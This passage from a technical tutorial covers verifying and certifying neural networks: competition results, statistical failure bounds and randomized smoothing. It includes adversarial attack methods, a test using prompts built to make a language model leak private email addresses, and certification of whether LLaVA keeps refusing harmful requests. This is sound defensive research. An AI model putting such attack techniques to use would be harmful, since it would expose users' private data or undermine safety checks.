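Covering the encoder as well would add millions of such operations. CLIP's image encoder would also add attention layers, which multiply computed values by each other. The convex hull argument would no longer apply, because the comparison isn't linear in the pixels.

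### The size of network that verifiers now handle

The latest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the track's 3,373 tasks (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples.

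A baseline tool called SuperSimple shows how much case splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample and computes linear bounds, but doesn't split cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in proofs, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed tasks that simple bounds could prove.

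The tasks vary widely in size, as a selection of the image classifiers shows:

| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |

How hard a property is to prove or refute depends on how many inputs vary and by how much, as well as on the network. VGGNet16's 138 million parameters are therefore a misleading guide to difficulty on their own. Its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and a region in which one pixel varies is far easier to analyse.

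The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same design as a standard ResNet18, but its input has about one fiftieth as many values as the images in Mangal and colleagues' case study. The gap is wider for CLIP, whose image encoder in that study is a transformer with roughly 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the transformers in the competition. The competition's transformers have two or three layers, classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and use a simpler replacement for one standard operation to make verification manageable.

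Even the best tool can leave properties undecided on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 robustness properties each and up to 1,000 seconds per property. The tool neither proved nor refuted 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5%. On one CIFAR-10 task, widening the network raised the undecided share from 6.6% to 14.3%.

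Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although two researchers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring a checkable proof whenever a tool claims that a property holds. For the linear programs above, the solver's multipliers already provide such a proof, up to rounding.

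Solvers typically reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs with limited precision, so rounding may make a tiny violation vanish when someone runs the network on the counterexample. Since 2026, the competition has required a counterexample's input to meet the constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Similar caution is warranted when a violation measure is very close to zero.

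### Writing the property in VNN-LIB 2.0

Using a general verifier instead of a hand-built linear program requires writing the property in a language the verifier accepts. Most tools read the constraints in VNN-LIB and the network in ONNX format. VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output, so a property can refer to the input pixels and ten class scores of ResNet18, but not to the embedding from which the concept scores come.

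The workaround is to build a modified network. Since the alignment map and the concept vectors are fixed, one can add two outputs that compute z · p_wheels and z · p_ears and compare them like class scores. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to such workarounds in *VNN-LIB 2.0* because the verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs in the product.

The new version lets a query refer to a hidden layer of the original network. For the running property, the query could declare the image as input, the embedding as a hidden layer and the class scores as output. It could then write the strength comparison as a weighted sum of the 512 embedding values. This query would cover a region of images and include the encoder.

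A query can also declare several networks, or several uses of the same one. It can therefore express the version of the property that uses CLIP's own encoder to score the images given to ResNet18. Such a query declares both networks, requires their inputs to be equal, and compares CLIP's scores whenever ResNet18 outputs truck.

Roy and colleagues also give the language a formal grammar, number types and an exact mathematical meaning, all of which version 1.0 lacked. Tools had interpreted the old format in incompatible ways, and users could not specify whether a property concerned real numbers or the rounded numbers computers use. ONNX has no formal definition of what a network file computes, so Roy and colleagues define the minimum such a definition must provide and build the language on that. They verified that the construction is consistent in Agda, a program for checking proofs.

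The new format was adopted quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and four benchmarks in the second track existed only in that format. Most tools could read most of the queries, but they fell back on the old version when a query used a construct they didn't support. Although the two-network property can now be stated, a verifier would still have to analyse both encoders together to prove it.

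## Estimating by sampling and searching for violations

A solver can search a region only if it has a formula for everything the model computes there. Such a formula is easy to supply for ResNet18's head and alignment map, but much harder for generative vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about an image in text. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that analysing the internals of such models does not scale, loses too much precision and requires access to parameters that companies keep private. But one can still run these models on chosen inputs, either drawing inputs at random to estimate the failure rate or searching for an input that fails, which would refute the property.

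### What a satisfaction rate estimates

Suppose inputs come at random from a fixed source, such as a camera or a program that renders scenes. The failure rate p is the probability that the next input violates the property e:

p = Pr(e is false at x), for x drawn from the source

The satisfaction rate over the source is 1 − p, which weights each failure by how often the source produces it. A property that fails on one draw in a thousand is therefore false over the scope but has a satisfaction rate of 99.9%. In an infinite region, a property can have exceptions even when p = 0, because a draw from a continuous source has zero probability of hitting any particular point.

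Mangal and colleagues use the term "satisfaction probabilities" for the shares of RIVAL10 test images that satisfied their specifications. These shares need a margin for sampling error when they are used to estimate probabilities for other photographs.

The running property, predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, restricts only images that the model labels truck. If ten classes are equally common, about 100 of 1,000 random images will get that label, and the other 900 satisfy the property automatically. The estimated failure rate for images labelled truck is therefore the fraction of those 100 on which the comparison fails.

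### An exact limit on the failure rate

If n independent inputs produce k failures, how high could the failure rate be? For a given p, the probability of seeing at most k failures is

Pr(K ≤ k) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n inputs fail. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it reaches 0.05. With any higher failure rate, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

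This is the Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial formula instead of an approximation. At most 5% of samples give an upper limit below the true rate, whatever that rate is.

With no failures, the sum has a single term, and the limit has a simple formula:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
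|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million inputs without a failure. In the truck example, finding no violations in 1,000 random images limits the overall failure rate to 0.3%. The limit for images labelled truck is 3%, because the sample contains only 100 of them.

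A single failure in 1,000 raises the limit to about 0.47%.

Many reports also give a lower limit, and usually allow a 2.5% chance of error for each limit. The upper limit for 1,000 samples without failure is then 0.37%.

### The corner that sampling misses

In the two-dimensional example used for the solver, the head outputs truck when w₁ ≥ w₂, and wheels > ears holds when w₁ > 2w₂. The head outputs truck at every point in the box [2, 3] × [0, 1.01]. The comparison fails only in a triangle at the upper left of the box, with corners (2, 1), (2, 1.01) and (2.02, 1.01). The triangle's area is ½ × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the box's area is 1.01, so violations fill about 0.01% of the box.

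The chance that 1,000 points drawn uniformly from the box all miss the triangle is

(1 − 0.000099)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

The sampler therefore finds no failure in 91% of cases and reports that at most 0.3% of the box violates the property. This report is correct even though the property is false over the box. The sampler would need about 30,000 points for a 95% chance of hitting the triangle at least once. The solver finds the corner (2, 1.01) directly, where ε = 0.8 × 1.01 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.008.

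With 512 coordinates, uniform sampling is practically useless for this purpose. Suppose every coordinate contributes equally to the difference between two scores, and the property fails only where the difference has moved at least halfway from its value at the centre of the box to its extreme at a corner. A solver can find that corner in seconds, but the region where the property fails takes up less than 2 parts in 10²⁸ of the box's volume. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent terms is far from its average.

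Whether the missed corner matters depends on where the inputs come from. Uniform sampling estimates the fraction of the box's volume where the property fails, but most of the box contains no embeddings of real photographs. Sampling real photographs and computing their embeddings would estimate how often the property fails in use, which may matter more than whether it fails anywhere in the box. This failure rate can be higher or lower than the one from uniform sampling, because many or few of the photographs' embeddings may lie in the bad corner.

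### Many properties at once

RIVAL10 has about 500 test images per class. If wheels > ears holds on all 500 unaltered truck images, then with 95% confidence the failure rate for that comparison is at most about 0.6% for trucks from the same source. But Mangal and colleagues formulated 522 comparisons. If each gets its own 95% limit, with a 5% chance of being too low, about 26 of the limits will be too low on average.

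The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the limits. The chance that at least one of m limits is wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so giving each limit an error chance of 0.05/m keeps the total at or below 0.05. This is true even if the errors are related, as they are here because many comparisons use the same images. With no failures anywhere,

1 − (0.05/522)^(1/500) ≈ 1.8%

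The number of comparisons rises 522-fold, but the limit for each one only triples, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the chance of error.

The 1.8% limit applies to each comparison separately. The share of truck images that fail at least one of the 72 truck comparisons could be higher, because a different group of images could fail each one. To limit that share, one can count an image as a failure if it fails any of the 72 comparisons. If all 500 truck images pass, at most 0.6% of all truck images fail any comparison, so the same limit holds for each comparison individually. Covering all ten classes this way requires ten limits instead of 522, each about 1.1%.

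Combining comparisons works well only when failures are rare. The comparisons that involve text fail often, so including one would ruin the result for the whole list.

Choosing properties after seeing the results causes the same problem as testing many properties. Someone who tests 522 comparisons and keeps the 300 without failures still needs to correct for 522, not 300. Mangal and colleagues used the training images to choose comparisons for their solver, so the test images can still give an estimate that the choice hasn't influenced.

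### Independent samples

The binomial formula assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one source. A thousand video frames from ten drives are not independent. In the worst case, all the frames of a drive pass or fail together, so there are effectively only ten samples, and a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%.

The plan also has to be fixed in advance. Someone who restarts after every failure will eventually get 1,000 passes in a row, even with a poor model.

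Both conditions are easier to meet when a program generates the inputs. Chaudhary and colleagues take this approach with Lumos, a programming language for writing random tests of language and vision-language models. A Lumos program produces one test each time it runs, and it defines which inputs are in scope and how likely each one is.

To keep the tests independent, every run starts from the same program state with fresh random numbers. Any outside tool the program calls must keep no memory between runs and must not change its behaviour. For example, if another language model judges the answers, it needs a new session for each run. It would be hard to guarantee that the judge's behaviour stays the same if a company runs it on its own servers and may update it without notice.

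### Driving scenes in Lumos

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test how well vision-language models answer questions about driving scenes. Their tests included a program for braking in rain.

1. Choose at random whether a barrier or an empty road lies ahead of the car.
2. Pass the choice, together with hard rain, to Scenic, a language for describing scenes. The driving simulator CARLA then renders an image from the car's viewpoint.
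3. Show the model the image and ask, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
4. Set the correct answer to yes if there is a barrier and no otherwise.
5. Record whether the model's answer matches.

The choice in the first step determines the correct answer, so the test needs no concept score and avoids the weaknesses of CLIP's scores. However, it depends on whether the simulated images resemble those a car's camera records.

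Two other scenarios use the same structure. In one, the road is clear for a turn, the question is whether a right turn is possible, and the answer is always yes. In the other, a barrier stands ahead, the question is whether a building blocks the route, and the answer is always no. Each of the three scenarios comes in clear weather and in hard rain, which makes six specifications.

The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, two open models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters each. Both are small and old by current standards, so the results describe them and not today's models. They always chose the likeliest next word, so each image had a single answer. Chaudhary and colleagues give 95% intervals for the rate of correct answers, which is 1 minus the failure rate, and a sample size of 200 for each:

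| Scenario | LLaVA, clear noon | Qwen2-VL, clear noon | LLaVA, hard rain | Qwen2-VL, hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 89–96% | 78–88% | 50–62% | 3–10% |
| Braking | 19–30% | 49–61% | 58–71% | 79–90% |
| Object recognition | 58–73% | 76–88% | 48–63% | 81–91% |

The sample sizes seem to have varied. Chaudhary and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL answered 83.2% of the clear-weather right-turn questions correctly, which is impossible with 200 answers but matches 208 correct out of 250. Some intervals, such as 50–62%, are also too narrow for 200 samples but fit 250. This difference in sample size is too small to affect any comparison between clear weather and rain.

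Chaudhary and colleagues describe the rainy right-turn result as incorrect and unsafe responses with at least 90% probability. The responses are incorrect by the specification, but it is doubtful that they are unsafe. In the failure shown for Qwen2-VL, the output advises against the turn because visibility is poor, which is overcautious. The failure shown for LLaVA is more alarming because the output describes the road as clear when a barrier stands directly ahead.

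High scores in the table can also be misleading. In the right-turn scenario, a model that always answered yes would score 100% without using the image. The braking scenario is a better test because its correct answer varies. If barriers and empty roads are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%. LLaVA scores well below this in clear weather, so either its answers tended to be the opposite of the correct ones, the scenes were unbalanced, or the text matching misclassified some of its answers.

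Both models brake more accurately in rain. Perhaps rain makes them more likely to advise stopping, which would also fit their poor results on right turns. The braking score can't confirm this, because it counts a missed barrier and a needless stop as the same kind of error. Separate programs would distinguish the two errors, and a user who cares about collisions would want the score for missed barriers on its own.

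### When the source changes

The right-turn results show how little a rate may mean for another source. A certificate based on clear weather would have promised at least 78% correct answers from Qwen2-VL, and in rain the rate was at most 10%. If a share q of the images shows rain, the overall rate is

q × (rate in rain) + (1 − q) × (rate in clear weather)

With the measured rates of 6.0% and 83.2%, an equal mix gives about 45% and one rainy image in five gives about 68%.

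After a milder change of source, the old limit on the failure rate can still give a new, weaker limit. If no input is more than r times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the failing inputs together are at most r times as likely, so the failure rate rises at most r-fold. For r = 10, a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. But the clear-weather program never produces rain, so no finite r covers a change to a source that does, and the program's certificate is no evidence about rainy images. In practice r is rarely known, because computing it requires the probabilities of images under both sources.

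### Combining sampled prompts with proofs

When a model chooses its words at random, results from a sample of answers might differ for other prompts or for other answers to the same prompt. In a test on text-only models, Chaudhary and colleagues remove the uncertainty about other answers to the same prompt. For each of 50 random prompts designed to extract a private email address, a verifier called Beaver computes proven lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model does not reveal the address. Lumos then averages these bounds over the prompts and adds a margin for the sampling of prompts.

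For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, they repeated this for ten addresses. On average, the probability of keeping the address private was between 0.52 and 0.76, so they conclude that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing it. The upper limit was 0.21 for three of the addresses and 1 for the other seven, so the method did not show any leak for those seven.

The figure of 0.21 is purely the sampling margin. With 50 prompts, the statistical method used here adds 0.2087 even if Beaver's upper bound is zero for every prompt. This margin would shrink with more prompts, but not with a better proof for each one. The average upper limit was also 0.76 when the prompts contained no adversarial text, so these bounds do not show that such text made Qwen3 leak more.

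### Searching for a violation of a concept property

Most randomly sampled inputs satisfy the property by a wide margin. A directed search instead uses each result to choose the next input. The best-known kind is an adversarial attack, which starts from an image the model labels correctly and looks for a small change that alters the label.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed searching for a change that breaks a concept property instead. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a longer paper with the same main title. One of their examples is

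¬octagonal ⇒ ¬stop sign

which is equivalent to "stop sign ⇒ octagonal" and so resembles the running property, where a label implies something about concepts. A search can break this rule by leaving the label at stop sign and changing the image until the network no longer registers an octagon. An ordinary attack would not count this as a success, because the label is still correct.

The search needs a number that shows how close the rule is to failing. Dankworth and colleagues obtain it in two steps. First, they use labelled examples to train a small linear detector for each concept on the network's hidden layers, without changing the network. They prefer this to CLIP because text similarity can make it hard to distinguish concepts that look alike, such as circle and octagon, and because simple shapes may be easier to read from earlier layers than from the final embedding.

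Second, they replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "and" becomes the smaller of two values, and "or" becomes the larger. Take the rule "red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign", read as "not (red and octagonal), or stop sign". With scores of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign, its truth value is

max(1 − min(0.9, 0.8), 0.95) = 0.95

If a change to the image lowers the stop sign score to 0.1, the truth value drops to 0.2, which violates the rule. If the same change also lowers the octagonal score to 0.3, the truth value is 0.7, because a sign that no longer registers as octagonal does not have to be a stop sign.

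The search uses projected gradient descent, a standard attack. It calculates how each pixel affects the truth value, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the truth value, and repeats. If a pixel moves more than the permitted distance from its original value, the method moves it back to that distance. Dankworth and colleagues allowed a distance of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is 30% of the way from black to white, a change that is easy to see.

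Both papers prove that outputs violating "red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign" are a subset of those lacking the label stop sign, since a violation also requires the labels red and octagonal. Dankworth and Schwalbe present the smaller search space as an advantage. It makes each violation found more specific, but violations in a smaller set are no easier to find, so the proof does not imply a faster search.

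### What retraining on the violations achieved

Dankworth and colleagues judged the violations mainly by how useful they were for training. They tested five kinds of network on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with rules such as "zero ⇒ circle". They also made a biased set of traffic signs by pasting a small rectangle into each image, with a different colour for each class, so that a network could learn the colour instead of the sign.

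They then retrained each network on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary label attacks and with a reversed search, which changes images so that the rules hold better. The table gives F1 scores for networks first trained on the biased signs. The F1 score combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Network | Before retraining | Label attacks | Rule violations | Reversed search |
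|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

Almost all the improvement comes from retraining of any kind. Retraining on rule violations adds at most 0.02 over retraining on label attacks, and this gain is larger than the spread between repeated runs only for the vision transformer. The gains on the larger networks are at best small, although Dankworth and colleagues call them significant. The comparison also leaves out networks retrained only on unaltered images, which would show how much, if anything, the attacks contribute.

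Retraining on rule violations also made the networks more resistant to ordinary label attacks. On attacked traffic signs, the original networks scored between 0 and 0.11, and the networks retrained on rule violations scored between 0.66 and 0.94. Retraining on label attacks did better still. The vision transformer scored 0.87 after that retraining, compared with 0.69 after retraining on rule violations. The 2025 paper had suggested that rule violations would be especially efficient training examples, but so far they look like a reasonable alternative to label attacks.

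Dankworth and colleagues chose not to use the rules' satisfaction rate as their main measure. A rule whose condition is never met holds on every image, so a network that uses only the coloured rectangle, and whose detectors find no octagons or circles, can score very well. A satisfaction rate is therefore more informative when reported with a count of how often the condition was met.

### Why a found violation settles the matter

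A single violation within the scope refutes the property, no matter how the search found it. Running the network and the detectors once on the altered image is enough to confirm the violation. A violation with a pixel change of 0.3 shows that the property does not hold for all changes up to 0.3, but it may still hold for all changes up to 0.1.

A search over pixels has an advantage over a solver that works on embeddings because it returns an image that the full network has processed, which shows that an image can produce the violation. It may still be unclear which component is at fault. If the altered sign still looks octagonal to a person, the octagon detector may have failed while the classifier was right to keep its label. The violation also doesn't show how often such failures occur, since a search may find an input that no camera would ever record.

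### Why a failed search proves nothing

In the two-dimensional example, a gradient search does far better than random sampling. It starts at the centre of the box, (2.5, 0.505), and moves each coordinate by 0.05 per step. After ten steps it reaches (2, 1.005), where ears already scores higher than wheels. This works because ε is linear, so the same direction leads uphill everywhere.

In a deep network, the direction can mislead or vanish. Suppose that along one line through the inputs, with t running from 0 to 1, the amount by which a property fails is

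v(t) = ReLU(t − 0.9) − 0.05

The property fails for t ≥ 0.95, where v(t) ≥ 0. A search that starts at t = 0.5 stops without finding a violation, because v is flat until t = 0.9 and small steps don't change it. Starting from several random points helps, but ten starts would still all land on the flat part 35% of the time. Calculating that figure requires knowing the formula for v. For a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to a violation, so the number of failed attempts can't be converted into a probability that the property is true.

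The binomial limit does not apply to the inputs a search visits either, because each depends on the ones before it. It does apply if one draws the starting images at random and counts how many lead the search to a violation. If none of 1,000 do, then with 95% confidence this search would succeed on at most 0.3% of images from that source, though a stronger search might succeed on many more. Sampling can support a claim about every point in a ball around an image if one changes the model, as randomized smoothing does by taking a majority vote over the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input.

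## Certifying all small changes to one image

Randomized smoothing replaces a model with a more stable one. The smoothed model adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the original model on them and returns the most common answer. The answers also show how far the image can change before the smoothed model's output could change. The central result of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) is a formula for this distance. The guarantee covers every image within this distance of the original.

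### From noisy copies to a radius

The noise is an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ, added to each colour value. With f for the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr(f(x + noise) = c)

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling.

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common answer, for example truck.
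2. Run f on n new noisy copies and count how many get that answer. Using new copies keeps the choice of answer from biasing the count.
3. Compute p, a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer truck, using the binomial bound from the previous section.
4. If p is above one half, report truck with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no certificate.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the answer "truck" and the permitted chance of error is 0.001, then p is about 0.87. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.56.

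### Why samples at one image cover the whole ball

Moving the image by a distance δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the share of copies labelled truck can't change much.

To find how much it can change, consider the least favourable model that still labels a share p of the original cloud as truck. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the movement it is closer by δ, and the share of copies labelled truck is

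Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

The guaranteed share is above one half whenever δ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.933 and σ = 0.5, the share falls to 84% at δ = 0.25, 69% at δ = 0.5 and 50% at δ = 0.75. Every other model with the same p keeps at least this share at each distance.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be any size and can even answer at random. Cohen and colleagues also show that, when all other answers count as one opposing class, this radius is the largest that can be certified from p alone, because at any greater distance some model with the same p would lose its majority.

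The certificate can be wrong only if the lower limit p obtained from the sample is wrong. If p is correct, the radius is valid for every point in the ball at once. The chance of error therefore applies to the whole certificate and needs no correction for the infinite number of points. However, the chance of error does add up over images, as it does over properties.

### How small the ball is

The best possible result is that all n copies get the same answer. The lower limit is then p = α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

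| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit p | Radius | Even change per colour value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 1.25 |

Using a thousand times as many copies multiplies the radius by only about 2.5, even if the model gives the same answer for every copy.

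The radius is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the image, which run from 0 to 1. Spreading a distance of 0.75 evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image changes each by 0.75/√150,528, or about 0.0019, which is about half the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

A change can also be concentrated on a few pixels, but turning even one white pixel black puts the image outside the ball for 10,000 copies, because it changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. Brightening the whole picture by a tenth of the colour range is a distance of about 39. The certificate therefore covers tiny adversarial changes, but no visible change in lighting or viewpoint.

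The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy is 194 units from the original, about 260 times the radius of 0.75. The original model has to recognise the object in such copies. Ordinary training doesn't prepare it for that, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, their classifier with σ = 0.5 was right on 57% of unaltered images, and right with a certified radius of at least 1 on 37%. The classifier with σ = 1 was right on 44%, and right with a certified radius of at least 3 on 12%.

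### Voting on a concept comparison

The same procedure can test a concept property if the vote is over whether each copy satisfies the property, instead of which class the model assigns it. Voting on the running property as a whole would be misleading, because heavy noise may stop the model from labelling the copies "truck", and the property holds automatically for any copy without that label.

Voting on the comparison itself is better. If wheels scores higher than ears on all 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, then wheels wins the majority vote at every image within a distance of 1.23 of the photograph, with an error chance of 0.001. The comparison could still fail on any one of those images without added noise.

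### Reusing the noisy copies for new captions

CLIP's classes are captions, so rewriting a caption creates a new classifier. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested whether similar captions give similar results in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*. The share of noisy copies that got the top class varied widely, even for sets of captions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98. A certificate for "a photo of a truck." therefore can't simply be reused for a reworded version.

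Repeating the whole procedure with 100,000 noisy copies took 67 seconds per ImageNet image for CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. Almost all of this time went into computing image embeddings, which don't depend on the captions. Nirala and colleagues' method, Open Vocabulary Certification, therefore saves the embeddings of the noisy copies the first time. For new captions, it computes the text embeddings, takes their dot products with the saved image embeddings, and counts the votes again.

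The resulting certificate is identical to the one from a full run on the same noisy copies, but it takes 1.44 seconds, most of it spent reading from disk, which is 46 times as fast as the full run. For five other CLIP encoders, the speed-up ranged from 70 to 1,012 times.

The method would suit concept comparisons, since each one is a vote between two sets of captions. At these speeds, checking the 72 truck comparisons from the RIVAL10 study on one photograph would take about 3 minutes instead of 80. To keep the total chance of error at 0.001, each comparison would be allowed an error chance of 0.001/72. For 100,000 unanimous copies and σ = 0.5, this lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.85. As with any sampled test, the user must choose the captions before seeing the votes.

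The saved embeddings take up about 205 megabytes per image for each noise level. They also can't be reused for a new photograph, which needs its own 100,000 runs through the encoder. In a variant that is 137 times as fast as a full run, Nirala and colleagues replace the saved embeddings with a normal distribution fitted to them. This variant sometimes overstated the radius. Lowering the estimated probability by 1% fixed this in their tests, but they have no proof that it always does, so the result is an estimate and not a certificate.

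Their radii also apply to images after CLIP's preprocessing, which resizes the picture and rescales its colours. The rescaling divides colour values by roughly 0.27, so a radius of 0.75 after rescaling corresponds to about 0.2 before. Nirala and colleagues report that CLIP's certified robustness is very limited when they measure it on the original images.

### A certificate for the embedding

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, apply smoothing to the encoder instead of the final answer. Their smoothed encoder returns the average embedding of the noisy copies. Let S be (1 + m)/2, where m is the average cosine between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the unaltered image. For every image within a distance δ, the cosine between its smoothed embedding and the original embedding is at least

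2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − δ/σ) − 1

If m = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed cosine at a distance of 0.25 is 0.57, so the embeddings of all images in the ball lie in a cone around the original embedding. Unlike the boxes of embeddings, this cone provably contains every embedding from the ball, though only for the smoothed encoder.

The cone in this example is too wide for a strength comparison. Suppose an image scores 0.25 for wheels and 0.19 for ears, and the cosine between the two concept vectors is 0.8. Wheels then scores higher throughout the cone only if the cone extends less than 5.4 degrees from its centre, which requires a guaranteed cosine above 0.995. The example's cosine of 0.57 allows about 56 degrees. Xia and colleagues add a trained module that makes embeddings more stable under noise, but at the main radius they report, the guaranteed cosine is only 0.5.

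### Sorting free-text answers into classes

A generative model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a vote over exact texts would rarely produce a majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a second model that sorts the answers. It can label them harmful or harmless, match them to a fixed list of robot commands, or group those that mean the same thing. The usual vote count and certified radius then apply to the sorted answers.

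Their experiments test whether LLaVA 1.6 still refuses harmful requests when the accompanying image changes. They keep the text of each request fixed, add noise to the image with σ = 0.5, and use Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to judge each answer. The permitted chance of error is 0.001.

On average, 100 noisy copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about 50% of the radius from 10,000. The ratios are similar when the copies are unanimous. The radii are then 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.60 for 10,000, so 100 copies give 61% and 47% of the larger radii. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single answer, because the processors handle them in parallel.

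Using far fewer samples shrinks an already small radius by 40% to 50%. Seferis and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, but it is substantial, although it may be acceptable if the alternative is no certificate. For at least one request, no number of samples would have helped, because most of LLaVA's answers were harmful.

Refusal is also unusually easy to certify with this method. The noise doesn't change the text of the request, so a model can often recognise that the request is harmful even when the image is unreadable. An unhelpful or meaningless answer also counts as harmless. But whether a car needs to stop depends on what the image shows, so the same noise could remove the information needed to answer that question.

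### When the sorter makes mistakes

The sorter may mislabel some answers. Let p now be the true probability of a harmless answer, q the probability that the sorter labels an answer harmless, and ε the sorter's error rate. Seferis and colleagues assume that harmful and harmless answers are equally likely to be mislabelled, so

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

Solving for p gives their correction:

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

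They conclude that if q is above one half and ε is below one half, the uncorrected q is a safe lower limit for p. This is right under their assumption, because random errors in both directions move q towards one half.

It fails if the errors are unequal. Suppose the sorter always recognises harmless answers but labels 10% of harmful ones harmless. If the true share of harmless answers is 45%, the sorter reports

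0.45 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.505

A slight majority of harmful answers now looks like a slight majority of harmless ones. The correction with ε = 0.1 increases this apparent harmless majority slightly, to 50.6%. With about 100,000 copies, the lower limit for q would typically exceed one half, and the method would certify the wrong majority.

The general formula uses two error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it in a form that dates back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. With s for the share of harmless answers that the sorter labels correctly and t for the share of harmful answers that it labels correctly,

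p = (q + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

For s = 1 and t = 0.9, the correction turns 50.5% back into 45%. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, s and t are normally unknown, so one has to estimate them from answers with known correct labels.

Unequal error rates occur in practice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It missed 9 of 70 similar pairs (12.9%) and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones (3.2%). The paper notes that the correction assumes the same error rates on the full set as on the labelled sample, so for smoothing, the labelled sample should consist of answers to noisy images.

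If only the dangerous error has a known limit, a cautious formula is still available. Suppose the sorter labels at most a share e of harmful answers harmless. Then q can't exceed p + (1 − p)e, whatever the other error rate is, and therefore

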